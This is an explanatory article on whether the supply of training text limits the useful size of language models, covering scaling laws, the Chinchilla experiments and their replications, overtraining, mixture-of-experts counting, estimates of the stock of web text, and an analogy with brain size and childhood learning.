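# Whether training data limits the useful size of neural networks, as childhood experience may limit brains

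## What it means for data to limit the size of a network

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple calculating units. Its behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets using examples. The best-known networks today are language models, which learn from text and produce it. Larger language models generally do better than smaller ones, but they need more text to train on, and people write new text much more slowly than companies add computing power. There may therefore be a size past which a larger network is not worth building because there is not enough for it to learn from. Biologists have similarly proposed that a big brain may be worth the energy it uses only in a species whose young have a long time to learn.

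Whether data limits the useful size of a network matters for forecasting AI progress. Some forecasters expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* responds to the objection that training data could not grow fast enough to sustain this process. It argues that automated researchers would invent a learning algorithm that needs far less data. This assumes the disputed point that current training methods, rather than large networks themselves, create the need for so much data.

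### How a language model learns

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". More precisely, the model predicts **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are single tokens, while the German *Trägheit* ("inertia") takes three.

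The adjustable numbers inside the network are its **parameters**. The network multiplies signals by some of them and adds others to signals as it turns the input text into the probabilities. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. Jurafsky and Martin say that models now range from under a billion parameters to many trillions. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from more than 15 trillion tokens.

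Training begins with random parameters, so the first predictions are worthless. The procedure runs a passage through the network and compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next. No person has to mark the right answer because, as lecture notes from Calvin University point out, the next word is already in the text. The **loss** measures the error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. If the next word is "all" and the model gave it a probability of 0.44, the loss on that word is 0.82. If the model gave it only 0.01, the loss would be 4.6. The procedure then works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats these steps over the whole training text.

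A model could reach a low loss on its training text by memorizing it, so researchers measure the loss on text they kept out of training. From here on, "loss" means the loss on this held-out text unless otherwise stated, and lower is better.

D is the number of tokens that the network processes in training, and U is the number of unique tokens, or the amount of distinct text available. An **epoch** is one full pass through that text, so a network trained for four epochs on 100 million unique tokens processes 400 million. **Compute** is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a standard language model, it is roughly 6 × N × D, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four to work out the adjustments. A network twice as large therefore takes twice as much compute to train on the same text.

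### A model too large for its data

The simplest kind of language model is a table of counts rather than a neural network, and it shows clearly what goes wrong when a model has too many parameters for its text. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) builds several such tables from the works of Shakespeare. The largest predicts the next word from the previous three, using counts of which words followed those three wherever Shakespeare wrote them in a row. Each entry in the table is a parameter, the probability that a particular word follows a particular run of three.

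Shakespeare used 29,066 different words, counting punctuation marks as words. A table that counts every possible four-word sequence would therefore need 29,066^4, or about 7 × 10^17, entries. His complete works contain 884,647 words, so even if he had never repeated himself, they could fill no more than about one entry in 800 billion, leaving the rest at zero. After "It cannot be", for instance, the table allows only six continuations: "but", "I", "that", "thus", "this" and a full stop. When Jurafsky and Martin used the model to generate text, it produced "It cannot be but so", a line from *King John*.

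This is **overfitting**, in which the model matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. On Shakespeare's own text, the four-word table predicts better than any shorter one. But a new play would soon include a valid sequence that Shakespeare never used, and the table would give that sequence a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the table's loss on the new play would be infinite. A table that used only the previous word would have 844 million entries, still far too many for the text, but it would fail less often.

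The table does badly because it is too large for the amount of text. Google once compiled counts of five-word sequences from a trillion words of English web pages, and at that scale the longer sequences become useful. Another remedy is **regularization**, which is any change to training intended to make it rely less on the accidents of the examples. For a table of counts, the simplest version adds one to every count before turning the counts into probabilities, so that none stays at zero. That would work very badly here, because the 29,060 words that never follow "It cannot be" would take nearly all the probability, leaving almost none for the six that do. Adding a small fraction instead of one does less damage. The strength of regularization has to suit the model and the data, so a poor result may mean only that someone chose the wrong strength.

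In neural networks the main form of regularization is **weight decay**, which pulls every parameter towards zero during training. The textbook *Deep Learning* writes its classic form as a penalty added to the error:

$$\tilde{E}(w) = E(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,w^{\mathsf T}w$$

Here w is the list of all parameters, E(w) is the ordinary error on the training data, and the last term grows with the square of each parameter. The number λ sets how strongly that term pulls the parameters toward zero. A parameter can stay large only if its size reduces the training error enough to offset the increase in the last term.

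Unlike the table, a neural network has no separate slot for each sequence of words. Every parameter that helps to handle "It cannot be" also helps with thousands of other phrases, so the network can apply what it learns from one phrase to the others. A network with more parameters than training tokens therefore doesn't face the same hopeless shortage of data as the four-word table. Only experiments can show whether having so few tokens per parameter hurts the network, and how much.

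### The analogy with childhood

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and extra connections between nerve cells do little for an animal until experience has shaped them. A larger brain may therefore be worthwhile only if childhood supplies enough to learn, just as a larger network may be worthwhile only if training supplies enough data. The related need-to-learn hypothesis in primatology proposes that large-brained animals have long juvenile periods because their skills take long to learn. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carl Shulman drew the parallel with AI directly, saying that humans have both a bigger model (a brain more than three times the size) and more training time than chimpanzees. He also explained why so few species have evolved this combination. An animal with an even chance of dying in any three months has one chance in 1,024 of living through thirty, so a long education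 and the larger brain that would have benefited from it are nearly always wasted.

### Best size for a budget, useful size and loss floor

"Data limits size" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

Suppose first that compute is scarce and text is plentiful. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, a fixed budget forces a choice. A budget of 1.2 × 10^21 operations will train one billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, or ten billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, or a hundred billion on two billion. At one extreme the network is too small to absorb what it reads, and at the other it hardly reads anything. Somewhere between lies the **best size for the budget**. With the best-known estimate, about 20 tokens per parameter, it would be roughly three billion parameters. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large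 Language Models*, the source of that estimate, describe the loss with a formula in which size and data have separate terms:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by finite training. A, B, α and β are positive constants estimated from experiments.

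No term in this formula rises when N grows and D stays the same. A network above the best size for its budget is a poor use of money, but by this formula it would still beat a smaller network trained on the same tokens. This is partly because the formula came from training runs that used less text than Hoffmann and colleagues had, so they were not studying what happens when a network is trained on the same text many times.

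Data can limit size in a stronger sense when the text is fixed and training has to repeat it. As parameters increase, the loss may fall to a minimum and then rise because of overfitting. The network's size at that minimum is its **useful size**, beyond which adding parameters does harm even with unlimited compute. The Shakespeare table shows this limit. The useful size depends on the training method as well as the text, since better regularization may move the minimum to a larger size or eliminate it.

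If the minimum does go away, data can still impose a **loss floor**. Here every additional parameter helps, but the loss approaches a value that no number of parameters will take it below. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, write it in a form like this, where U is the amount of unique text:

$$L_U(N) = E_U + \frac{A_U}{N^{\alpha_U}}$$

As N grows without limit, the second term vanishes, leaving E_U as the floor on the loss. In an invented example, the floor is 3.0, a network of one billion parameters reaches a loss of 3.4, and each doubling of size halves the remaining gap. Two billion parameters give 3.2 and four billion give 3.1. At 64 billion the loss is 3.006, and another doubling would still help, but only by about 0.003. Kim and colleagues suggest that when compute is abundant and text is not, one should compare training methods by their floors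 rather than by their results at any one size. This makes sense only because the floor depends on the training method as well as the text, so another method might reach a lower loss with the same text.

The three limits can lead to different conclusions about the same network. Suppose the owner of the three-billion-parameter model, trained on some 63 billion tokens, gets ten times the compute but no new text. With unlimited text, the best use of the new budget would be about ten billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. Instead, the owner can train 30 billion parameters on the same 63 billion tokens. By the 20-to-1 ratio, this network is ten times too large for its data. It may still be better than the original, depending on the useful size, and the floor limits how much better it can be.

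People who apply these ideas to brains often confuse two claims. In an online discussion titled *Chinchilla scaling already suggests the human brain is too big* (Chinchilla is the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their estimate), one participant asked whether another meant that, with a lifetime's data, "adding more neurons simply doesn't help", or only that, with this many neurons, one would prefer to have more data. The second claim can easily be true while the first is false. The idea of a best size for a budget is also hard to apply to animals, because brain size and length of childhood do not draw on a single budget. A larger brain uses more energy, while a longer childhood increases the risk of an early death. As Shulman noted, that risk compounds with time, whereas the cost of a longer training run rises roughly in proportion to its length.

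### Where the analogy may fail

A learner's **sample efficiency** is how little data it needs to reach a given level of performance. Children are far more sample-efficient than language models. A five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words, according to *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023), while the models learn from trillions of tokens. The human brain also has vastly more connections than a child hears words. If the networks' ratio of 20 tokens per parameter applied to brains, and words were the only data, the human brain would be far too large for its data. Either a shortage of data limits size much less than the ratio suggests, or the two cases are not comparable.

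One reason for doubt is that synapses, the connections between nerve cells, are not parameters. Counting each synapse as one parameter is convenient, and *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) does so, but it calls the equivalence highly uncertain. The number of synapses may underestimate the brain's equivalent number of parameters, because the branches of a single nerve cell may carry out calculations of their own. It may also be an overestimate, because much of what happens in a synapse may be irrelevant to the brain's computation. The essay repeats the AI researcher Steven Byrnes's comparison with a real transistor, which a physicist needs 22 parameters to describe but a computer uses only as an on-off switch.

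Sensory experience also differs from text. Children see and handle the things whose names they learn, and they hear much of their language in conversations they take part in. Frank lists both facts among the possible reasons for their efficiency. There is no agreed way to count sensory data. One could assign vision a number of bits and a number of snapshots per second, but the same participant in the online discussion asked what would make that number right, rather than one twice or half as large. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, doubts that the quantity of sensation matters much. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), he observes that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. This is a good argument against explanations based on the volume of sight or sound, but a weaker one against explanations based on acting in the world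 and talking with other people, since blind and deaf people do both.

Finally, a newborn's brain begins with a **prior**, meaning whatever a learner brings to a task before it sees any data. Frank mentions that infants may be born with some basic knowledge of objects, agents and events, or with a brain structure that makes such knowledge quick to acquire. Patel replies that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, while the parameters of a leading model fill terabytes, so evolution cannot have stored a trained network in it. That seems right, but it is evidence only against a prior in the form of finished connections. Patel thinks evolution probably supplied something more like the settings and goals of the learning process, which could take up very little space. These would also count as part of the training method, which affects both the useful size and the loss floor. A brain with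 a good prior might therefore benefit from far more synapses than its experience would otherwise justify, while a network that starts from random parameters might not benefit from extra size in the same way.

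## How compute-optimal training ties model size to data

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter dates from 2022. Before that, the usual advice was to make networks much larger while increasing the amount of text far less. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, and looked for the size that gave the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues summarized this as a recommendation to use ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

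OpenAI's GPT-3 followed the same year, with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two tokens per parameter. Over the next two years, the largest models grew to 530 billion parameters, but their training text stayed at about 300 billion tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their trends could not continue forever. They had measured how much data a model needs to avoid overfitting, and found that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much. Their recommended split of compute added data more slowly than that. At roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, the loss predicted for this split fell below what their measurements allowed for that much data. They guessed that language models might reach their best possible performance around there, give or take a factor of ten. This was an early estimate of a size limit set by data, but later work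 removed its basis by revising the exponents.

### The Chinchilla experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

One method was to train each size of model for four different lengths of time, then find the run that had reached the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The size of the best model and the number of tokens it had processed both grew as compute to the power 0.50.

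In another method, the researchers fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations. For each budget, they trained models of many sizes, giving the larger ones fewer tokens, and fitted a parabola to the losses to find the size with the lowest loss. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the matching number of tokens as compute to the power 0.51. The researchers got similar results on a different web dataset and on computer code.

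Finally, they fitted a formula for the loss to the results of all the runs and used it to calculate the best split. The exponents were 0.46 and 0.54.

If both exponents are 0.5, model size and training data should grow in proportion. Ten times the compute should go into a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on about 3.2 times as many tokens.

To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues compared two models that used about the same training compute. Gopher, an existing model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, and did worse in only four subjects. On BIG-bench, another collection of tasks, it scored 65.1% against 54.4%. Chinchilla also predicted text better, though Hoffmann and colleagues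 put less weight on this because four times as much training text is more likely to include some of the test passages.

The comparison is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget, but much weaker evidence for a ratio of exactly 20, because it includes only two runs at that scale.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues mostly blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it over about 130 billion tokens in every run, so when they took results from earlier in a run, the learning rate was still too high. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed out that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters.

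The learning-rate explanation was mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) recreated the 2020 setup and corrected it step by step, using over 900 training runs. On one web dataset, the exponent for model size started at 0.84. (The original was 0.88 before an adjustment to 0.73.) Counting the computation in the network's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out, lowered it to 0.71. The original warm-up was so long that small models could use up their allotted computation before it ended, and shortening it lowered the exponent to 0.60. Matching the decline in the learning rate to the length of each run lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the training settings separately for each model size then brought it to 0.50, without any decline in the learning rate.

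In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the difference to how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers. These make up a large share of a tiny network's parameters but a negligible share of a large one's. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to simulate models of the sizes in the 2020 study, excluded the embedding parameters, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny networks and got 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. The small models therefore mattered mainly because mistakes in counting and tuning have much larger effects on them.

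### Deriving the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula introduced earlier, which adds a size term, A/N^α, and a data term, B/D^β, to the loss E of a perfect predictor. They estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling N shrinks the size term by 21%, and doubling D shrinks the data term by 18%.

Compute is fixed at C = 6ND, so choosing N also determines D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

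$$L(N) = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. At the lowest loss, the slope is zero:

$$-\alpha A N^{-\alpha-1} + \beta B\left(\frac{6}{C}\right)^{\beta} N^{\beta-1} = 0$$

Multiplying by N and putting D back in place of C/(6N) gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At the best split, then, making the model 1% larger would reduce the loss by as much as training it on 1% more tokens. If one of them helped more, it would pay to move compute towards it. Solving for the two quantities gives

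$$N_{opt} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D_{opt} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

The best amount of data, D, therefore grows as model size, N, to the power α/β. If α and β are equal, data grows in proportion to model size, so the ratio D/N is the same at every compute budget. If α were twice β, doubling the model size would require four times the data.

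### The replication and the corrected constants

At Chinchilla's scale, the original constants give about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20 per parameter and the other two methods also gave about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the mismatch to mistakes in the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 of the runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. After leaving out five outliers, they obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

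Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that the program that fitted the original constants had stopped before reaching the best fit. Their paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. Its margins of error were far too small. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

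For a model with one trillion parameters, the condition for the best split becomes

$$D^{0.3658} = \frac{0.3658 \times 2085.43}{0.3478 \times 482.01} \times (10^{12})^{0.3478} \approx 67{,}900$$

This gives D ≈ 16 trillion tokens, or 16 per parameter. Training would take about 10^26 operations, some 170 times as many as Gopher. The other estimates for a model of this size are higher:

| Method | Exponent for size | Exponent for tokens | Tokens for a trillion parameters |
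|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss during training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 21.2 trillion |
| Valleys at fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 26.5 trillion |
| Loss formula, original fit | 0.46 | 0.54 | 94.1 trillion |
| Loss formula, corrected fit | 0.51 | 0.49 | 16 trillion |

Without the faulty fit, the range is 16 to 27 trillion. These estimates agree fairly well, considering that the largest model in the experiments had 16 billion parameters, about a sixtieth of the size in question.

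Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the parameter counts in the original paper differed by as much as 15% from those implied by the models' described designs. Refitting the formula with three different versions of the counts left the ratio close to 20 each time. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number to every count made the ratio rise or fall with compute, because an additive error, such as leaving out embeddings, matters more for a small model.

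Both checks reuse Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, so they cannot show whether other text or training methods would give the same ratio. New experiments suggest that growing model size and data in proportion is a more reliable rule than using 20 tokens per parameter. Porian and colleagues' final setup gave 14 to 16 tokens per parameter on one dataset and 11 to 22 on another. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports 10 to 12 on two large web datasets, with no clear trend as compute increased. Twenty is best treated as a rough figure for one combination of text and training method.

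### Why the exponents might be nearly equal

There is no settled explanation. Liu and Gore (2026) make the most direct attempt in *Neural Scaling Universality*, where they argue that α and β are both one third.

Their argument for data starts with the softmax, the last step of a language model, which turns scores into probabilities. As the model becomes more confident about the next token, the softmax responds less to changes in the scores, so each training step lowers the loss by less. Liu and Gore calculate that the remaining loss falls as the number of steps to the power −1/3. When all the text is new, the number of tokens grows with the number of steps, so the same exponent applies to D.

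For size, they separate a network's width (how many numbers represent each token) from its depth (how many layers process it). A network has to represent more concepts than those numbers have room for, and the resulting interference falls in proportion to 1/width. The layers make similar small corrections whose errors partly average out, so the loss from limited depth falls as 1/depth. The number of parameters, N, is about 12 × width² × depth. If width and depth grow together, N grows as the cube of the width, and the loss from limited size falls as N to the power −1/3.

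The corrected exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 fit this well. But Liu and Gore acknowledge that the hypothesis needs more testing, and other fits don't all give one third. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, got 0.112 for size and 0.126 for data with a formula that combines the two terms differently. Proportional growth requires only that the two exponents be close to each other, as these are. However, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe a mathematical analysis of simplified models in which the exponents for the best allocation depend on the complexity of the data and the task.

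If Liu and Gore are right, training needs more steps rather than more new text, at least when the text is varied enough. Repeating text would then be a good substitute for finding more of it, and experiments can test this directly.

### Larger models on the same text

The 20-to-1 ratio only describes how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data, so a developer can still build a larger model. The corrected formula estimates how much the developer loses by doing so.

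The formula predicts a loss of 1.974 for Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training a trillion-parameter model on the same number of tokens would take 14 times the compute and reduce the loss to 1.925. With unlimited text, the best use of that compute would be to train a model of about 285 billion parameters on 4.9 trillion tokens, for a loss of 1.915. The trillion-parameter model would therefore achieve five-sixths of the improvement possible with that compute, even though it would have only 1.4 tokens per parameter, about a twelfth of the best ratio.

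This calculation probably overstates how well the larger model would perform. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five outliers, the runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4. Some of the larger models in that group had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute, and nobody has explained why. Huang and colleagues found that adding the size and data terms, as Hoffmann and colleagues did, made the errors about three times larger than in a formula where the scarcer of the two dominates. Under such a formula, extra parameters help little once data is clearly the scarcer resource.

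Researchers often apply scaling formulas well outside the range they tested. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) lists 13 of 24 published experimental designs as failing its test for covering enough different ratios of training tokens to parameters. One of the 24 studies trained models on 7.6 to 488 tokens per parameter, then made recommendations for models trained on fewer than 0.7. Applying the formula to a brain calls for the same caution, because a brain's ratio would be even lower.

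### Why developers overtrain

Compute-optimal training minimizes the compute used to train a model and ignores the compute used to run it afterwards. A developer trains a model once but runs it for every token it processes or generates, and the compute per token is roughly proportional to the model's size. Developers therefore often **overtrain**, or train a smaller model on many more tokens than the compute-optimal number. Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers tended to do this because of hardware constraints.

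Meta's Llama 3 8B, with eight billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, is an extreme case. By the corrected formula, a model with 34 billion parameters and about 640 billion tokens would reach the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute. But it would cost four times as much to run. At about two operations per parameter for each token, the smaller model makes up for its extra training after processing some 11 trillion tokens, which is plausible for a popular model. (The constants come from other text, so these are only rough figures.)

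| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 889 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |

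Overtraining is now normal for small models. Huang and colleagues collected published figures for 257 models. Among those with one to ten billion parameters that use all their parameters on every token, the median was 1,040 training tokens per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives a further reason to overtrain. Some users have a model attempt the same problem many times, which makes running costs matter even more.

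A shortage of text therefore does not keep these models small. Llama 3 8B's 15 trillion training tokens would be enough for a model with 750 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

### Counting parameters in mixture-of-experts models

So far, N has meant every parameter in the network, because a standard ("dense") network uses all its parameters to process every token. Many recent models use a **mixture of experts** instead. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that each expert layer in these models contains many blocks of parameters, called "experts", and a small component called a router selects one or a few of them for each token. The other experts are not used for that token but still take up memory.

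Such a model has two sizes, its total parameter count and the number of parameters it uses on each token. Suppose it has a trillion parameters in total, uses 30 billion of them on each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion, the same as for a dense model with 30 billion parameters. It has 500 tokens per active parameter but only 15 per total parameter. By the 20-to-1 rule, it is therefore heavily overtrained if we count active parameters and slightly short of data if we count all of them. The rule comes from dense models, so it does not settle which count to use.

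*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that both counts matter, and that the best ratio depends on the task. Memorization benefits from more total parameters relative to the data. Accuracy on reasoning problems peaked at about 20 tokens per total parameter and fell at higher and lower ratios. The decline among the models with the most parameters suggests a limit on useful size for these particular tests, but the loss need not follow the same pattern. At the same ratio, models that used more experts on each token did better on reasoning problems, so too little computation per token may also have held back the largest models.

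## How much text exists and how fast training uses it

At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion tokens. No developer had disclosed a training set that large before 2025. *Will we run out of data?* (2022), by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate of how much text exists. They revised the estimate heavily in 2024. Most of them worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development.

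### Estimating the stock

Nobody can count the words on the web directly, so the revised estimate combines three approximate numbers. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A token takes up about four bytes. Together, these numbers give about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, Villalobos and colleagues put the indexed web at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. The page count is the least certain of the three and could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

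Internet users uploaded an estimated 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024 and about 3,100 trillion across all years. That total includes text that search engines cannot reach, so it is an upper limit on the size of the indexed web and a check on estimates of it.

The effective stock is the raw count adjusted for quality and repetition. Much web text does nothing to improve a model, and experiments with filters suggested that developers can use 10% to 40% of what remains after they remove duplicates. Training on the same text more than once can also improve a model. Experiments suggested that repetition could add at most the equivalent of 3 to 15 times the original amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues capped this gain at five times, because the higher figures would take far more passes than developers normally make. The two adjustments partly offset each other. In their summary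 of the revision, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) give an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

The figure of 300 trillion tokens includes repetition. If repetition multiplies the stock by three to five, the figure corresponds to 60 to 100 trillion unique tokens.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open model from the company Reflection AI, can be used to check the quality adjustment. Reflection started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion after removing exact duplicates. Excluding non-English pages, these held 111 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates left 52.7 trillion, simple rules about features such as document length left 19.5 trillion, and classifiers trained to recognize good text left 9.7 trillion. The rules and classifiers together therefore kept 18% of the deduplicated text, well within the range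 that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. But near-duplicates made up more than half of the 111 trillion tokens. If they make up the same share of the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens, the estimated stock is about twice as large as it should be.

### Supply against demand

The text on an average web page has grown by 2% to 4% a year since 2013, and the number of internet users is growing at about the same rate. The number of pages is harder to track, so Villalobos and colleagues allowed for total growth of 0% to 10% a year. At 3%, the stock of text would take 23 years to double.

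Demand grows much faster. The compute used to train frontier language models has increased about fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The compute-optimal number of tokens rises roughly with the square root of compute, so this alone would multiply demand by 2.2 a year, doubling it every ten months. Actual training sets grew at a similar rate of 2.4 times a year between 2010 and 2024, by Villalobos and colleagues' count. (A different Epoch AI page gives 3.7 times.)

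The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, a thirtieth of the effective stock. If they kept growing 2.4-fold a year, they would match the stock in just under four years. Villalobos and colleagues' median estimate for when this happens is 2028, with an 80% chance that it falls between 2026 and 2032. Because training sets grow so fast, even a large error in the estimated stock has little effect on the date. Ten times as much text would last only about two and a half years longer.

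This was still the standard estimate in late 2026. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an October article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, repeated the 2026–2032 range, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) took its figure for the amount of available web text from the 2024 revision.

### Training sets that developers have disclosed

The figures up to August 2025 are from Epoch AI's list, except the one for Llama 4 Scout, which is Meta's own. The last two are from *DeepSeek V4* and the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

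| Model | Date | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 18 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | about 40 trillion, including images |
| Qwen3 235B | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| GLM-4.5 | August 2025 | 23 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | more than 32 trillion |
| Beam | November 2026 | 23.8 trillion |

If training sets had kept growing by 2.4 times a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, they would have reached about 140 trillion by November 2026. The disclosed training sets are much smaller. A shortage of good text is one possible reason. Another is that nearly all of them were used for open models, whose developers generally have less compute than the leading labs. OpenAI and Google did not report how large the training sets for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were, so the largest sets may well be secret. Epoch AI lists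 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but this looks like an estimate calculated from the training compute.

Beam is the most informative case, because Reflection also published the number of unique tokens, 13.7 trillion. On average, training made 2.3 passes through the code, 2.1 through the science and technical text, and 1.5 through the English web text. Reflection repeated some sources to give the model more exposure to valuable material and to fill out the training run. It was short of text that met its standards, but not of text in general. It had discarded more than 90% of the web text it collected in English and technical subjects, and training made only 0.7 of a pass through its text in other languages.

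The gap is even wider for the largest open collection, DCLM-Pool. It contains 240 trillion tokens from the part of Common Crawl gathered before 2023, but its best-known filtered version keeps only 3.8 trillion. As Mohri and colleagues point out, that is too little for a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters, even with repetition. (They go on to argue for much less filtering.)

### How large a model the stock could feed

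Dividing an amount of text by the number of tokens per parameter gives the size of model it can support:

| Text | Tokens | Model size at 20 per parameter | At 100 | At 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Pool after filtering | 3.8 trillion | 190 billion | 38 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Beam's unique tokens | 13.7 trillion | 690 billion | 137 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Effective stock, low | 100 trillion | 5 trillion | 1 trillion | 50 billion |
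| Effective stock, central | 300 trillion | 15 trillion | 3 trillion | 150 billion |
| Effective stock, high | 1,000 trillion | 50 trillion | 10 trillion | 500 billion |

By the central estimate, there is enough text to train a compute-optimal model with 15 trillion parameters. That is more than five times the size of Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) describes as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 is also a mixture of experts that uses only 16 of its 896 experts at a time. Training the larger model would take about 2.7 × 10^28 operations, more than 50 times as many as the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. Compute would therefore have to grow a great deal before text became the tighter limit on compute-optimal training.

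Overtraining, which means using more text per parameter than is compute-optimal, makes models cheaper to run but reduces the model size that the stock of text can support. At 100 tokens per parameter, five times the compute-optimal ratio, the stock is enough for a model of only three trillion parameters, and Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to exhaust it by 2027. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, it is enough for only 150 billion parameters, and they projected that it would run out in 2025. Training that smaller model would take about 2.7 × 10^26 operations, roughly half as many as the largest known run.

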